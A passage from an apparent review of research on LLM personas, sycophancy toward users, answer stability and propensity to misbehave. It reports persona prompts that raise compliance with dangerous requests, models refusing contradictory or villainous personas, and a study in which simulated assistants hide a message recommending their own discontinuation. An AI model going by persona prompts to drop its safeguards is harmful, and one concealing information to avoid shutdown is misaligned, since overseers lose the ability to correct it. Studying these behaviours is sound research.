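Such associations may cause more trouble when a persona contradicts them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) call a persona *incongruous* if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, as with a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Real people often combine traits this way. In the survey data they used, 44.5% of Americans who identified as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

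The researchers asked seven models to write statements from each persona's point of view, and GPT-4 judged whether the statements supported the assigned stance. On political topics, 92.5% of the statements did for congruous personas and 75.9% did for incongruous ones. The gap across all topics was 9.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 100% for congruous personas and 83.5% for incongruous ones on politics, but had no such gap on gender, where it scored 98.0% and 98.6%.

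Newer small models still have difficulty with personas whose views defy expectations. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, report that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters tend to drift toward generic answers in these cases. Given a survey respondent's background, Llama 3.1 8B predicted the person's actual answers 28.8% of the time, and extra training raised this to 40.7%. Both figures combine typical and unusual views, so they do not measure the difference in accuracy between them. Debevc and colleagues found that an economically left-wing and socially authoritarian persona failed to make most Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models more authoritarian, although larger models separated the personas more clearly. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model refusing to adopt personas that it treated as contradictory.

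The evidence is thinner for the leading commercial models. *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash write about migration as six personas, each defined by four traits. Three native Nepali speakers labeled the 108 texts without knowing which personas the models were given. Individual traits matched the instructions 59–77% of the time, but all four matched in only a third of the texts.

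The researchers conclude that the models struggle to hold several traits at once, but their figures suggest that errors on individual traits are enough to explain the result. If errors on the four traits were independent, all four would match about 24% of the time, and the models did slightly better than that. Some of the mismatches may also come from the readers, since native speakers agreed only moderately when they labeled real comments in the same way.

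Personas with a collectivist Nepali outlook did as well as those closer to Western individualism, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap of less than about 20 percentage points. The comparison was also about cultural distance rather than rare combinations of traits, so it leaves open whether the strongest models have overcome the weakness found in 2024.

### Sounding like a character and acting on its values

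A model can introduce itself as a villain and still refuse harmful requests. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two separate scores. *Persona-adoption depth* is how consistently the model identifies with the character, including when the user asks it to step out of the role. *Value drift* is how much more harmful the character makes the model's behavior, measured mostly by whether it complies with dangerous requests and how it answers moral questions. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and another language model grades the replies.

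The researchers turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with the persona tied to a formatting tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt giving only the name | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt with an instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

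Both system prompts made the model firmly identify as Voldemort, but the one with the additional instruction caused more than three times as much value drift. Asking the model who it is would miss most of this difference. A prompt that gives only a name leaves it unclear whether the role extends to requests for harmful advice, so the model may still refuse them as it usually does.

Responses also varied between models. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached an adoption depth of 0.96, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35. Claude rarely refused the questions about its identity and usually answered them as an assistant.

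Value drift counts only changes toward harm, so a benign persona scores near zero even when it alters many other answers. The results also depend on question wording. On one test of a fine-tuned persona, the score fell from 0.80 to 0 when the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one. They tested most combinations of model, persona and method with only eight samples per question, so small differences are unreliable.

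Harmless personas can also be shallow. Sturgeon, Africa and Black studied characters from earlier periods, such as Darwin in 1882, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified as the character every time, but its answers to broader questions about the world averaged only 59 out of 100 for staying in character. Fine-tuning on in-character conversations raised this to 87. The fine-tuned model still defended false beliefs from the period only 14% of the time when the researchers had it state a belief and then challenged that belief. A more extensive method that trained the model on the character's worldview raised this to 62%. Prompting alone also produced little change in measurements of the model's internal activity.

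### Political steering through the system prompt and the user's message

Most of these experiments put the persona in the system prompt. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) also tried to steer models through the user's message. They asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom and measured how much each model's answers differed between left-wing and right-wing prompts.

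System prompts that told a model to answer as, for example, a left-wing political consultant had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1. Adding positions on nine issues, such as gun control and immigration, made little difference. Putting four political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's message as examples produced much larger shifts, mainly on economic questions. More examples increased the effect.

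The researchers changed both the location of the political content and its form, from descriptions of positions to worked examples, so it is too early to conclude that users have more influence than operators. A fair comparison would put identical text in both places. The audit by Bućan and colleagues also showed that system prompts are not always weak.

In a further test that cast doubt on these shifts, Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions so that "yes" meant less freedom. A model that had adopted a political position should have reversed its answers, but most models shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected. The exceptions were Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The researchers suspect that the models had seen similar questionnaires in training. Alternatively, some prompts may have made "yes" more likely regardless of what the question meant, although the researchers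 had balanced the yes and no answers in their examples.

The final experiment used both versions of the questions in six languages. The two GPT-5 models adapted in every language, while most other models adapted only a little. Llama 3.3 70B hardly adapted in English, although it had taken on Voldemort's identity almost completely in the *Personascope* tests. A model can thus seem highly or barely steerable depending on the trait and the method.

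### What steerability implies about a model's own tendencies

High steerability shows that a model can adopt a persona, but not how it would behave without one. It is therefore weak support for the conclusion some people draw from it, that the model has no tendencies of its own. How easily a model can be steered toward a position can be nearly unrelated to whether it holds that position by default. Liu and colleagues compared models' default answers to survey questions with their ability to argue for each side, and found that the models were more steerable toward their default side only 51.5% of the time, which is about chance.

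A more direct test is to remove the persona and see whether the behavior changes. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models continue them by playing the characters. At 3,846 points where a character made a consequential choice, they replayed the choice without the character's personality and goals, keeping only the name, location and factual memories. A judge model rated how forcefully the character acted on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line, for example by threats or theft. It also judged which steps would fit the persona.

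Interviews within the stories confirmed that the models stayed in character. But in about three-quarters of the choices, what the model did without the persona was already within the range that the persona allowed. The persona demonstrably changed the rating, while keeping it within that range, in fewer than one in five choices. Someone who saw only the finished story would therefore credit the persona with many choices that the model would have made anyway.

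The personas' true influence was probably larger than this, because two different actions can get the same rating on a five-step scale. The earlier part of the story also remained in the model's input, and the model had written some of it while playing the persona.

Another reply to the inference from steerability is that a tendency is evidence of a disposition if it persists under personas that call for something else. The stories in *ANIMASK* drifted in a common direction despite their different characters, becoming calmer and less likely to resolve their conflicts than the originals. But when a persona called for crossing a line, characters played by five of the six models did so about four times in five, so the models' caution was not absolute.

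Behavior that persists across personas is convincing evidence of a model's own dispositions only if the personas call for different behavior. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave models randomized personas and found that the models' answers consistently favored avoiding harm and being fair. The researchers interpret this as a bias in the models. But most people care about harm and fairness, so a model that portrayed ordinary people accurately might give similar answers.

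Villains provide a better test because they call for the opposite values. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models portrayed characters less faithfully the less moral the characters were. A model's general ability as a chatbot was a poor predictor of how well it played villains, which is evidence against a simple lack of skill. Models with strong safety training did particularly badly, which suggests that they acquired the tendency in training.

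Persona prompts also leave differences between models in how consistently they play a given role. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gave 15 models a moral questionnaire under many personas. The most susceptible model changed its answers from persona to persona only 1.6 times as much as the least susceptible. But consistency within a single persona varied more than tenfold across models, and almost all of that variation was between model families, such as Claude and GPT.

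A clear failure to follow a persona reveals a model's disposition only under the conditions tested. A model that cannot play a convincing villain may treat an ordinary user the same way as one that plays villains well. A single failed prompt also does not show that the tendency is fixed, since GPT-4.1 showed little value drift when told only that it was Voldemort and far more when told to stay in character.

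## Experiments that change only who is asking

A persona prompt orders a model to change, so a large shift may show only that the model follows orders. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the model's role alone and changing what it learns about the person asking. They keep the question the same and measure whether the answer moves toward what that person probably thinks. This gives sycophancy a measurable definition:

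shift toward the user = *d* × (score with the cue − score without it)

The cue is whatever reveals something about the user. The multiplier *d* is +1 if the user's presumed view lies at the high end of the scale and −1 if it lies at the low end. A negative result means the model's answer moved away from the user's presumed view, which makes the model responsive but not sycophantic.

The definition works only when the cue does not affect the right answer. The umbrella author's savings affect whether the author can afford the risk, so an assistant that answers that question differently for rich and poor authors may be giving good advice. The definition does work for a question about how often it rains in the town, because the author's savings do not affect the rainfall.

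A persona prompt and an asker cue can be worded almost identically. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave models questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes, with openings such as "You are a CFO" and "I am a CFO". They measured how far each opening moved a model's answers from its default. These distances have no direction, so they measure how much a model responds but cannot by themselves show whether it moved toward the user. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) found that the two phrasings had similar effects on the political answers of older models such as ChatGPT 3.5.

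Later evidence suggests that the model's role and the user's identity can still have separate effects. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave five models political personas and varied what the models knew about the user. The persona accounted for roughly 11% to 25% of the variance in a model's political position, but at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user moved it. An operator who assigns a political persona may therefore change the assistant's initial position without making it any harder for users to shift.

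### A conservative asker and a progressive one

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave models questionnaires that researchers commonly use to measure political bias and changed only who was asking. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz and Pew's surveys of Americans.

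The models first answered all 1,643 questions with no introduction, which produced 9,858 answers. The researchers then took the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, added the two quizzes, and asked these 587 questions under six conditions. That produced another 21,132 answers, for a total of 30,990. One condition had no introduction. In the other five, the prompt introduced the asker as a conservative Republican ("As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the ..."), a progressive Democrat, an academic auditor, a researcher at a progressive think tank, or a researcher at a conservative one.

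For the survey questions, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to compare each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. It measures how far answers would have to move along the ordered options to turn one set into the other.

| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Academic auditor | Within 5 points of no introduction |
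| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six became closer to Republicans on most of these questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six moved from the left half of the scale to the right half. GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to +2. Random variation was too small to explain the results. When the researchers repeated the survey questions, the typical spread among answers to a conservative asker was about a fifth of the average shift.

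Measured as distance, the models moved about eight times as far toward the conservative asker as toward the progressive one. As with the political personas, a ceiling could explain the difference, because the models already leaned left. The published shares fit that explanation well, since they imply that the models moved through 35% to 77% of their available room after the progressive introduction and 39% to 82% after the conservative one. The two cues may have been about equally strong relative to that room. The distance measure also has a limit, because a single chosen option cannot exactly match the divided answers of real Democrats.

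The models may also read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to sound conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes but argue that it cannot explain everything. Models that leaned further left without an introduction moved further right with the conservative one (a correlation of .80 across the six models). The researchers would expect models with firm political commitments to resist such an instruction instead.

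The correlation between where a model starts and how far it shifts is weak evidence about whether the models were accommodating the asker or obeying an instruction. Suppose three models start at −1.2, −0.8 and −0.4, and the introduction brings all of them to +0.5. They move by 1.7, 1.3 and 0.9 points, so the starting point predicts the shift perfectly, whichever of the two they were doing.

### The asker a model infers when nobody is named

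The eightfold asymmetry depends on treating the condition without an introduction as neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that it is not, because the models may already infer who is asking and what that person wants to hear. If they infer a progressive asker, an introduction as a progressive Democrat adds little information, while an introduction as a conservative Republican changes the inference. An audit would then record some accommodation of the inferred asker as the model's own position.

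To test this, they had the models state, for each of the 30 most partisan survey questions, which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear" before giving their own. When the asker gave no introduction, the models picked the answer most characteristic of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most characteristic of Republicans 11% of the time. The Democratic figure rose to 87% for a progressive asker and fell to 19% for a conservative one. In a separate test, models described the likely asker in their own words. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

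These reports are not direct evidence of what produced the answers. A model's account of its own processing can be wrong, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, and the question may prompt the model to invent an asker it would not otherwise have represented. The models may also have assumed that an unknown person wants whatever answer the models were already going to give. In that case, their own lean would produce the 75%, not the reverse.

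Two of the study's smaller results also count against the strong claim that the models' left lean is largely an accommodation to an imagined academic. First, when the models rated the unnamed asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly the midpoint. Second, a different ordinary asker should reduce the lean substantially if the claim is right, but the three that the researchers tried had little effect. A student doing civics homework made almost no difference. "An ordinary American answering a survey" and a retiree with a mailed survey each moved the answers away from Democrats by about 0.03 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. GPT-5 moved more than the other models, by 0.14 for the ordinary American.

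The experiment provides strong evidence that a model answers differently when the asker says they are conservative, and weaker evidence that its usual left lean comes from inferring that the asker is progressive. It does not provide a neutral baseline, and more testing may not either, because a model's default answers to such a questionnaire are its answers to an unspecified asker. Without the introduction, the multiple-choice question looks like a survey, and if the asker is introduced as an "ordinary American", the model may guess that person's politics too.

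The gap between a model's answers to the progressive and the conservative can be calculated without a neutral baseline. A baseline is needed only to divide that gap into a leftward and a rightward part. An audit that reports answers to several kinds of asker therefore does not have to decide which of them is neutral.

### Political cues in wording, premises and biographies

People rarely state their party before asking a question, but their wording may reveal their politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to such signals. They define *ideological mimicry* as a systematic shift in a model's stated position toward the political position signaled in the interaction. They asked ten models about ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scored the answers on a five-point scale.

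One test changed only the terminology, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". Another changed the premise, so that a question about immigration mentioned either pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth. The difference between opposing versions averaged 0.74 points for terminology and 1.14 for premises. Ten models, two kinds of cue and two answer formats gave 40 comparisons. All 40 were statistically significant in a simple test, and 38 remained significant after the researchers accounted for similarities among questions on the same topic.

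Changing the terminology reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs in the multiple-choice format, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

The premise results are harder to interpret because the two versions make different claims. Suppose a model agrees, at 4 out of 5, both that immigration helps growth and that it strains public services. The scoring reverses the scale for the second statement, turning the 4 into a 2, and records a gap of 2 points. But the model's position has not changed, since both statements can be true. A tendency to agree with any statement would produce the same gap. The terminology test is easier to interpret, although "illegal" changes how the migrants are described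 as well as identifying the speaker.

The biography test comes closest to changing only the asker. The researchers put a short description of the user before neutral survey questions, varying the user's political ideology, race, gender, age and education. All eight models in this analysis shifted their answers toward the stated ideology. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The other traits had small and inconsistent effects. These models therefore reacted mainly to stated politics and much less to group membership from which politics might be guessed.

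The researchers excluded Gemini from the biography analysis because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts, and it more often failed to answer when the user was conservative. Declining to answer one group more often is a way of treating users differently, and a study that scores only completed answers will not measure it.

Compared with the neutral survey wording, terminology and premises moved answers 0.74 points toward the side that liberal biographies also favored, but only 0.23 points toward the other side. Törnberg and Schimmel found the opposite asymmetry. The cues and scales differ, but the contrast is a reason not to conclude that models are generally easier to move to the right.

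### Stored profiles and long conversations

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied cues from stored notes and past conversations. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as *agreement sycophancy* if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

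Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversation history, with a short memory profile based on that history, or with unrelated conversations of the same length. The figures below are percentage-point changes from the no-history condition.

| Model | Memory profile | Student's conversations | Unrelated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45 | +12 | +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33 | +2 | not reported as an increase |
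| GPT-4.1 mini | +16 | +4 | +5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | no significant change | +25 | +15 |
| GPT-5.1 | no significant change | no significant change | not reported as an increase |

In some models, the unrelated conversations produced much of the effect of the real ones, even though they contained nothing about the student. Without this control, the researchers would have attributed changes to the user that any long text might have caused. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, so some of the 45 points for Gemini may reflect that instruction, which in a commercial product would come from the operator.

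The study also measured *perspective sycophancy*, meaning how closely a model's explanations of political topics reflected the user's views. Students rated explanations that two models wrote with and without the students' conversation history. The history alone made no significant difference. When the model could accurately infer the students' views, its explanations moved closer to them by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

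In a larger experiment, the content of a user's profile mattered, not just its presence. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with that user. They counted *inappropriate agreement*, meaning replies that fail to challenge a claim that calls for correction. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised the rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Adding a different user's profile instead changed the rate little.

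The increase varied widely between models. It was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. It also depended on the profile's position in the input. When the researchers inserted a long conversation about mathematics and science between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.87 points. Without the profile, that conversation lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, unlike the unrelated conversations in the student study, so extra text does not always change models' behavior in the same direction.

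Conversations that revealed a personality increased inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points even without a profile and when they came from a different user, so matching cannot explain the whole effect. Because the users and their claims were invented, these figures measure sensitivity to a cue, not how often deployed assistants mirror their users. Measuring that requires records of real conversations.

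### Why a single sycophancy score can mislead

A model that responds little to one kind of cue may respond strongly to another. In the main part of their experiment, Fu and colleagues gave 13 models either a description of the user's political group or an opinion with no identity attached. They measured how much the models' comments on news items differed between the left-wing and right-wing versions of each cue, on a scale from −10 to +10. Kimi K2.5 moved 15.8 points toward the group's presumed position but 5.2 points away from a stated opinion. Llama 3.3 70B moved 4.6 points toward the group's presumed position and 10.3 toward a stated opinion. The models' rankings on the two kinds of cue had a correlation of −.76, so the models most sensitive to identity tended to be the least sensitive to opinions.

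When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right, in line with the group's stereotype rather than the user's stated opinion. In a test that used only opinions, though, Kimi would appear resistant to its users.

Identity appeared in the system prompt and opinions in the user's message, so some of the difference could be due to location. The researchers swapped the locations for two models, and both cues still had significant effects. Location is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although two models are too few to confirm the ranking of all 13.

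Different sycophantic behaviors also appear to be separate inside models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with a user's false claim (for example, that 18 − 12 is 5), agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with the user.

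A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. For each behavior, the researchers averaged the activations for examples that showed it and subtracted the average for examples that did not. The result is a direction in the space of activations. If the model uses that direction to produce the behavior, adding it to the activations while the model writes a reply should make the behavior more common. If two behaviors share a mechanism, changing one should also change the other.

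In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly the same in the early layers but almost unrelated by layer 25. Adding the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the other two behaviors by little more than 1 point at most. The praise direction changed praise by 9.3 points and the other behaviors by less than half a point. The effects were less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

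A developer could therefore reduce a model's flattery and leave it just as willing to confirm false beliefs, which is the more dangerous behavior. A score that combines the two might still improve. The evidence on praise comes mainly from compliments that the researchers inserted into simple answers, so spontaneous flattery may be less distinct from confirming false beliefs.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, propose a finer division into agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval and agreeing to avoid conflict. In their tests on Gemma 2, a classifier given only the text identified the type 57.8% of the time, while the activations separated all three perfectly. However, a different persona prompt produced each type, so the activations may partly reflect the prompts. Without personas, the types were still 96.7% separable, but the situations that induced them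 also differed. The result makes distinct types plausible but does not show that models flatter ordinary users for three different reasons.

### Adapting the words and adapting the facts

An assistant should often adapt its reply to the user. A child who asks why it rains needs simpler words than a meteorologist does, and a grieving person may need a gentler tone. These changes serve the user as long as the assistant does not also change what it presents as true. One way to check is to imagine the child and the meteorologist swapping replies. The meteorologist might find the explanation written for the child incomplete but should not find it false.

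Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, measured two kinds of adaptation separately in nine models. *Affective alignment* covers tone, such as emotional validation and deference. *Epistemic alignment* covers whether the model adopts the user's beliefs or framing. They gave the models randomly chosen descriptions of users, including their age, education and personality, and had a judge model compare the replies with ones written without the descriptions.

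The descriptions generally made replies more validating and deferential, but their effect on substance depended on the task. When users asked for personal advice, the models became less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. When users asked whether they had behaved badly, the models' acceptance of their framing did not change significantly. In debates, the models became more open to the user's position. A warmer reply can thus be more independent in substance, so a test that counts warmth as sycophancy would wrongly score the advice replies as more sycophantic.

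In longer debates, Qwen3 235B abandoned its position more often when its opponent drew on personal experience. The comparison included no other model, and the personal stories may also have supplied new arguments. Changing one's mind because of a good argument is not sycophancy, so a stricter test would present the same argument with and without the personal details.

Adapting to the user can also conflict with the operator's instructions. In a small exploratory test, system prompts misdescribed the user. One said the user was a young child, when the user was an adult discussing family finances. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes noticed the mismatch in its written reasoning but kept explaining everything in a child's terms. In another scenario, the prompt described the user as an expert cardiologist, and the model concluded that it could drop its assigned persona and changed its explanations to suit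 the person it inferred the user to be.

Only seven conversations with this model were complete, and some simulated users asked directly for simpler or more advanced explanations, so the model may just have been doing what they asked. The examples still show that a model can identify a user correctly without adjusting its replies. Researchers who looked only for changed replies would wrongly conclude that the model had not identified the user.

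## Whether behavior holds across rewordings and situations

Researchers test for *invariance*, which means that the behavior stays the same when only something that should not matter has changed. For example, an assistant that praises the umbrella plan when asked "Is this a good idea?" should also praise it when asked "Would you call this idea a good one?" If it doesn't, the first test may have measured a reaction to particular words, or the tendency may be real but too narrow to call a tendency to praise plans.

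A model's answer can change between two versions of a question without a failure of invariance. The model may answer the same question differently on a second run by chance. The new version may also describe a different situation, in which case a sensible assistant should change its answer. For example, an umbrella shop in a rainy town deserves a better review than one in a dry town.

### Telling noise, wording and situation apart

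Random variation alone can reverse a noticeable share of a model's answers. If a model condemns an act with probability *p* and otherwise excuses it, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* = .96, this is 7.7%, so a rewording that reverses 7.7% of such verdicts may have had no effect.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests models' verdicts on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits to the text reversed 7.5% of the verdicts. But verdicts also changed 4–13% of the time when the prompt stayed the same, so most of those reversals could be noise. Retelling the events from another point of view reversed 24.3%, which noise cannot explain. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the small edits but changed with the point of view.

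It is debatable whether that is a fault. The events are the same in both versions, which is a reason to expect the same verdict, but a first-person account comes from an interested party, so it is reasonable to discount it a little. Some other edits in the study clearly changed the evidence. Models put more blame on narrators who admitted to a pattern of similar behavior, as a fair judge might. They also often put more blame on narrators who justified themselves, whereas simple flattery would have led them to blame those narrators less.

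Some effects persist when prompts are reworded. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested whether five models that accept images would abandon correct answers under several kinds of pressure, each worded in several ways. How often the models gave in varied more between kinds of pressure than between wordings of the same kind, with a standard deviation 2.1 times as large on the log-odds scale. Wording affected the rate but did not change the ranking of the kinds of pressure.

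Random variation between replies can raise a sensitivity score. *SyPS* (2026) gives each model one score for how often it is sycophantic under a neutral prompt and another for how often its sycophancy changes between versions of the prompt with different social cues. The second score compares the replies to each pair of versions. A model that is sycophantic one time in ten regardless of the cues would still get 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 on the second score. Running each version several times would reveal this random variation.

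### When wording moves answers as much as the choice of model

Researchers often use survey questions to say which culture a model resembles. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, checked whether such answers are steady enough for that. They gave 12 models ten questions about subjects such as trust, national pride and abortion. Answers to these questions place countries on a well-known map of cultural values, with one axis running from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. For each question, the researchers calculated three standard deviations:

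| Standard deviation | What varied |
|---|---|
| Seed | The starting number for the random choices, over 10 runs of one prompt |
| Prompt | The system prompt, over 30 versions with three tones and ten descriptions of the respondent |
| Between models | The model, using each model's average answer |

They then combined them:

noise-to-signal ratio = (seed + prompt) / between models

Suppose a model's answers to a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds and 1.0 across prompt wordings, while different models' average answers have a standard deviation of 1.2. The first two add up to 1.5, which is 1.25 times the third, so a single answer to one wording is weak evidence of how this model differs from the others.

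The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that produced usable answers. The median was 0.87 and the worst was 5.56. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six questions and the smaller GPT-4o mini's on two, so a larger model was not necessarily steadier. Changing the tone of the system prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the gaps between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

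Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that nobody should interpret a model's exact position until the measurement passes this check, and they recommend excluding questions with a ratio above 1. A coarser finding held up: with the neutral tone, all ten models they could place on the map, including models from China, were in its self-expression half.

The threshold is stricter than it may seem, for two reasons. First, independent sources of noise normally combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above, that gives 1.12 instead of 1.5 and lowers the ratio from 1.25 to 0.93. Second, the threshold applies to a single answer. If the 30 prompts were independent samples of possible wordings, the error in their average would be about 18% of the prompt standard deviation. Averaging can therefore support many comparisons that one prompt cannot.

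Some of the variation between prompts comes from differences in their meaning rather than noise. One system prompt made the model a world citizen, who might reasonably express less national pride. Every system prompt also told the model that it was a human being, so the answers partly show how a model portrays people, as with other persona prompts.

Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad left its ratio undefined for those questions, because counting the missing answers as zero variation would have made the model look perfectly reliable. That was right for a measure of cultural values, but a measure of refusal would show fully consistent behavior across these prompts.

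A question can also be reliable for most models and unreliable for one. The question about homosexuality had a low median ratio of 0.57, partly because four models always gave the highest score. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of the other 29 prompts differently from the first. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale, so most of the changes were small.

### Nudges and irrelevant stories

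How a choice is presented can affect the decision even when the options stay the same. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models a game that psychologists had used with people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden, and the player loses points for each entry they reveal. A *nudge* changes the presentation without removing an option, for example by offering one basket as the default.

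People chose the default basket 51% of the time when it wasn't presented as the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it about as often as people did when it wasn't presented as the default, and every time when it was. When the game instead suggested a basket at the start, people chose the suggested basket 37% of the time and the models chose it 62–99% of the time.

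Accepting the default was usually sensible because it was the basket with the most prizes, and models that accepted it earned about as much as people. The early suggestion pointed to a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest entry for free. All the models earned less than people in that condition, so they either gave this limited information too much weight or otherwise played badly. GPT-4o had matched people at about 171 points without a suggestion, but with one, no model averaged more than 159, compared with 172 for people.

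All eight models are now old. A later study led by Cherep, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), found that recent models trained to reason sometimes respond to nudges about as much as people do, but they do so inconsistently and use a lot of computation.

In Shaw and colleagues' experiments with unrelated emotional stories, reasoning also reduced the stories' influence on clear-cut moral choices but did not remove it. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it increased the stories' influence in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

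Qwen3-4B's written reasoning suggests a possible cause. After a story about an untidy roommate, the model considered that the user might be in a bad mood and that this might influence the decision. A bad mood is relevant to predicting what someone will do but not to deciding what is right, so the model may have been answering a different question from the one the researchers intended.

### What changes a model's willingness to misbehave

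*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared several influences on *unsanctioned behavior* in one experiment. Unsanctioned behavior means actions that the people involved would disapprove of. In one simulated office, for example, an assistant that selects important messages for the chief executive could hide one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. The study tested 23 models in 11 such environments and collected 628,653 samples.

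They varied 12 features of the environments independently. They called six of them strategic, because theories of goal-seeking AI predict that these should matter:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| A stated goal for the AI | Instructions to avoid misaligned behavior |
| A conflict between the AI's goals and people's | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
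| A threat to replace or restrict the AI | Instructions on how to reason |
| Human review of its actions | The amount of irrelevant content |
| Whether misconduct would achieve its aim | The date |
| Whether its reasoning is private | The name of the tag around its reasoning |

The researchers focused on how these changes affected misconduct rather than on its overall rate. Experimenters can often find some scenario in which a model misbehaves, so a high rate may show only that the scenario was good at provoking misconduct. If a model hides the message mainly to preserve itself, removing the threat should make it do so less often.

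They estimated each effect with a logistic regression:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂)

Here *p* is the probability of misconduct, *b* is the starting level for a particular model and environment, and each *c* is the amount that one factor's setting adds. These amounts are in log odds, like the persona effects described earlier, so adding ln 2 doubles the odds.

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each group improved the regression's predictions over a version with no factors. Let *A* be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, *B* from the others alone and *C* from all 12. The strategic share is the average of two fractions:

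strategic share = ½ × [*A* / *C* + (*C* − *B*) / *C*]

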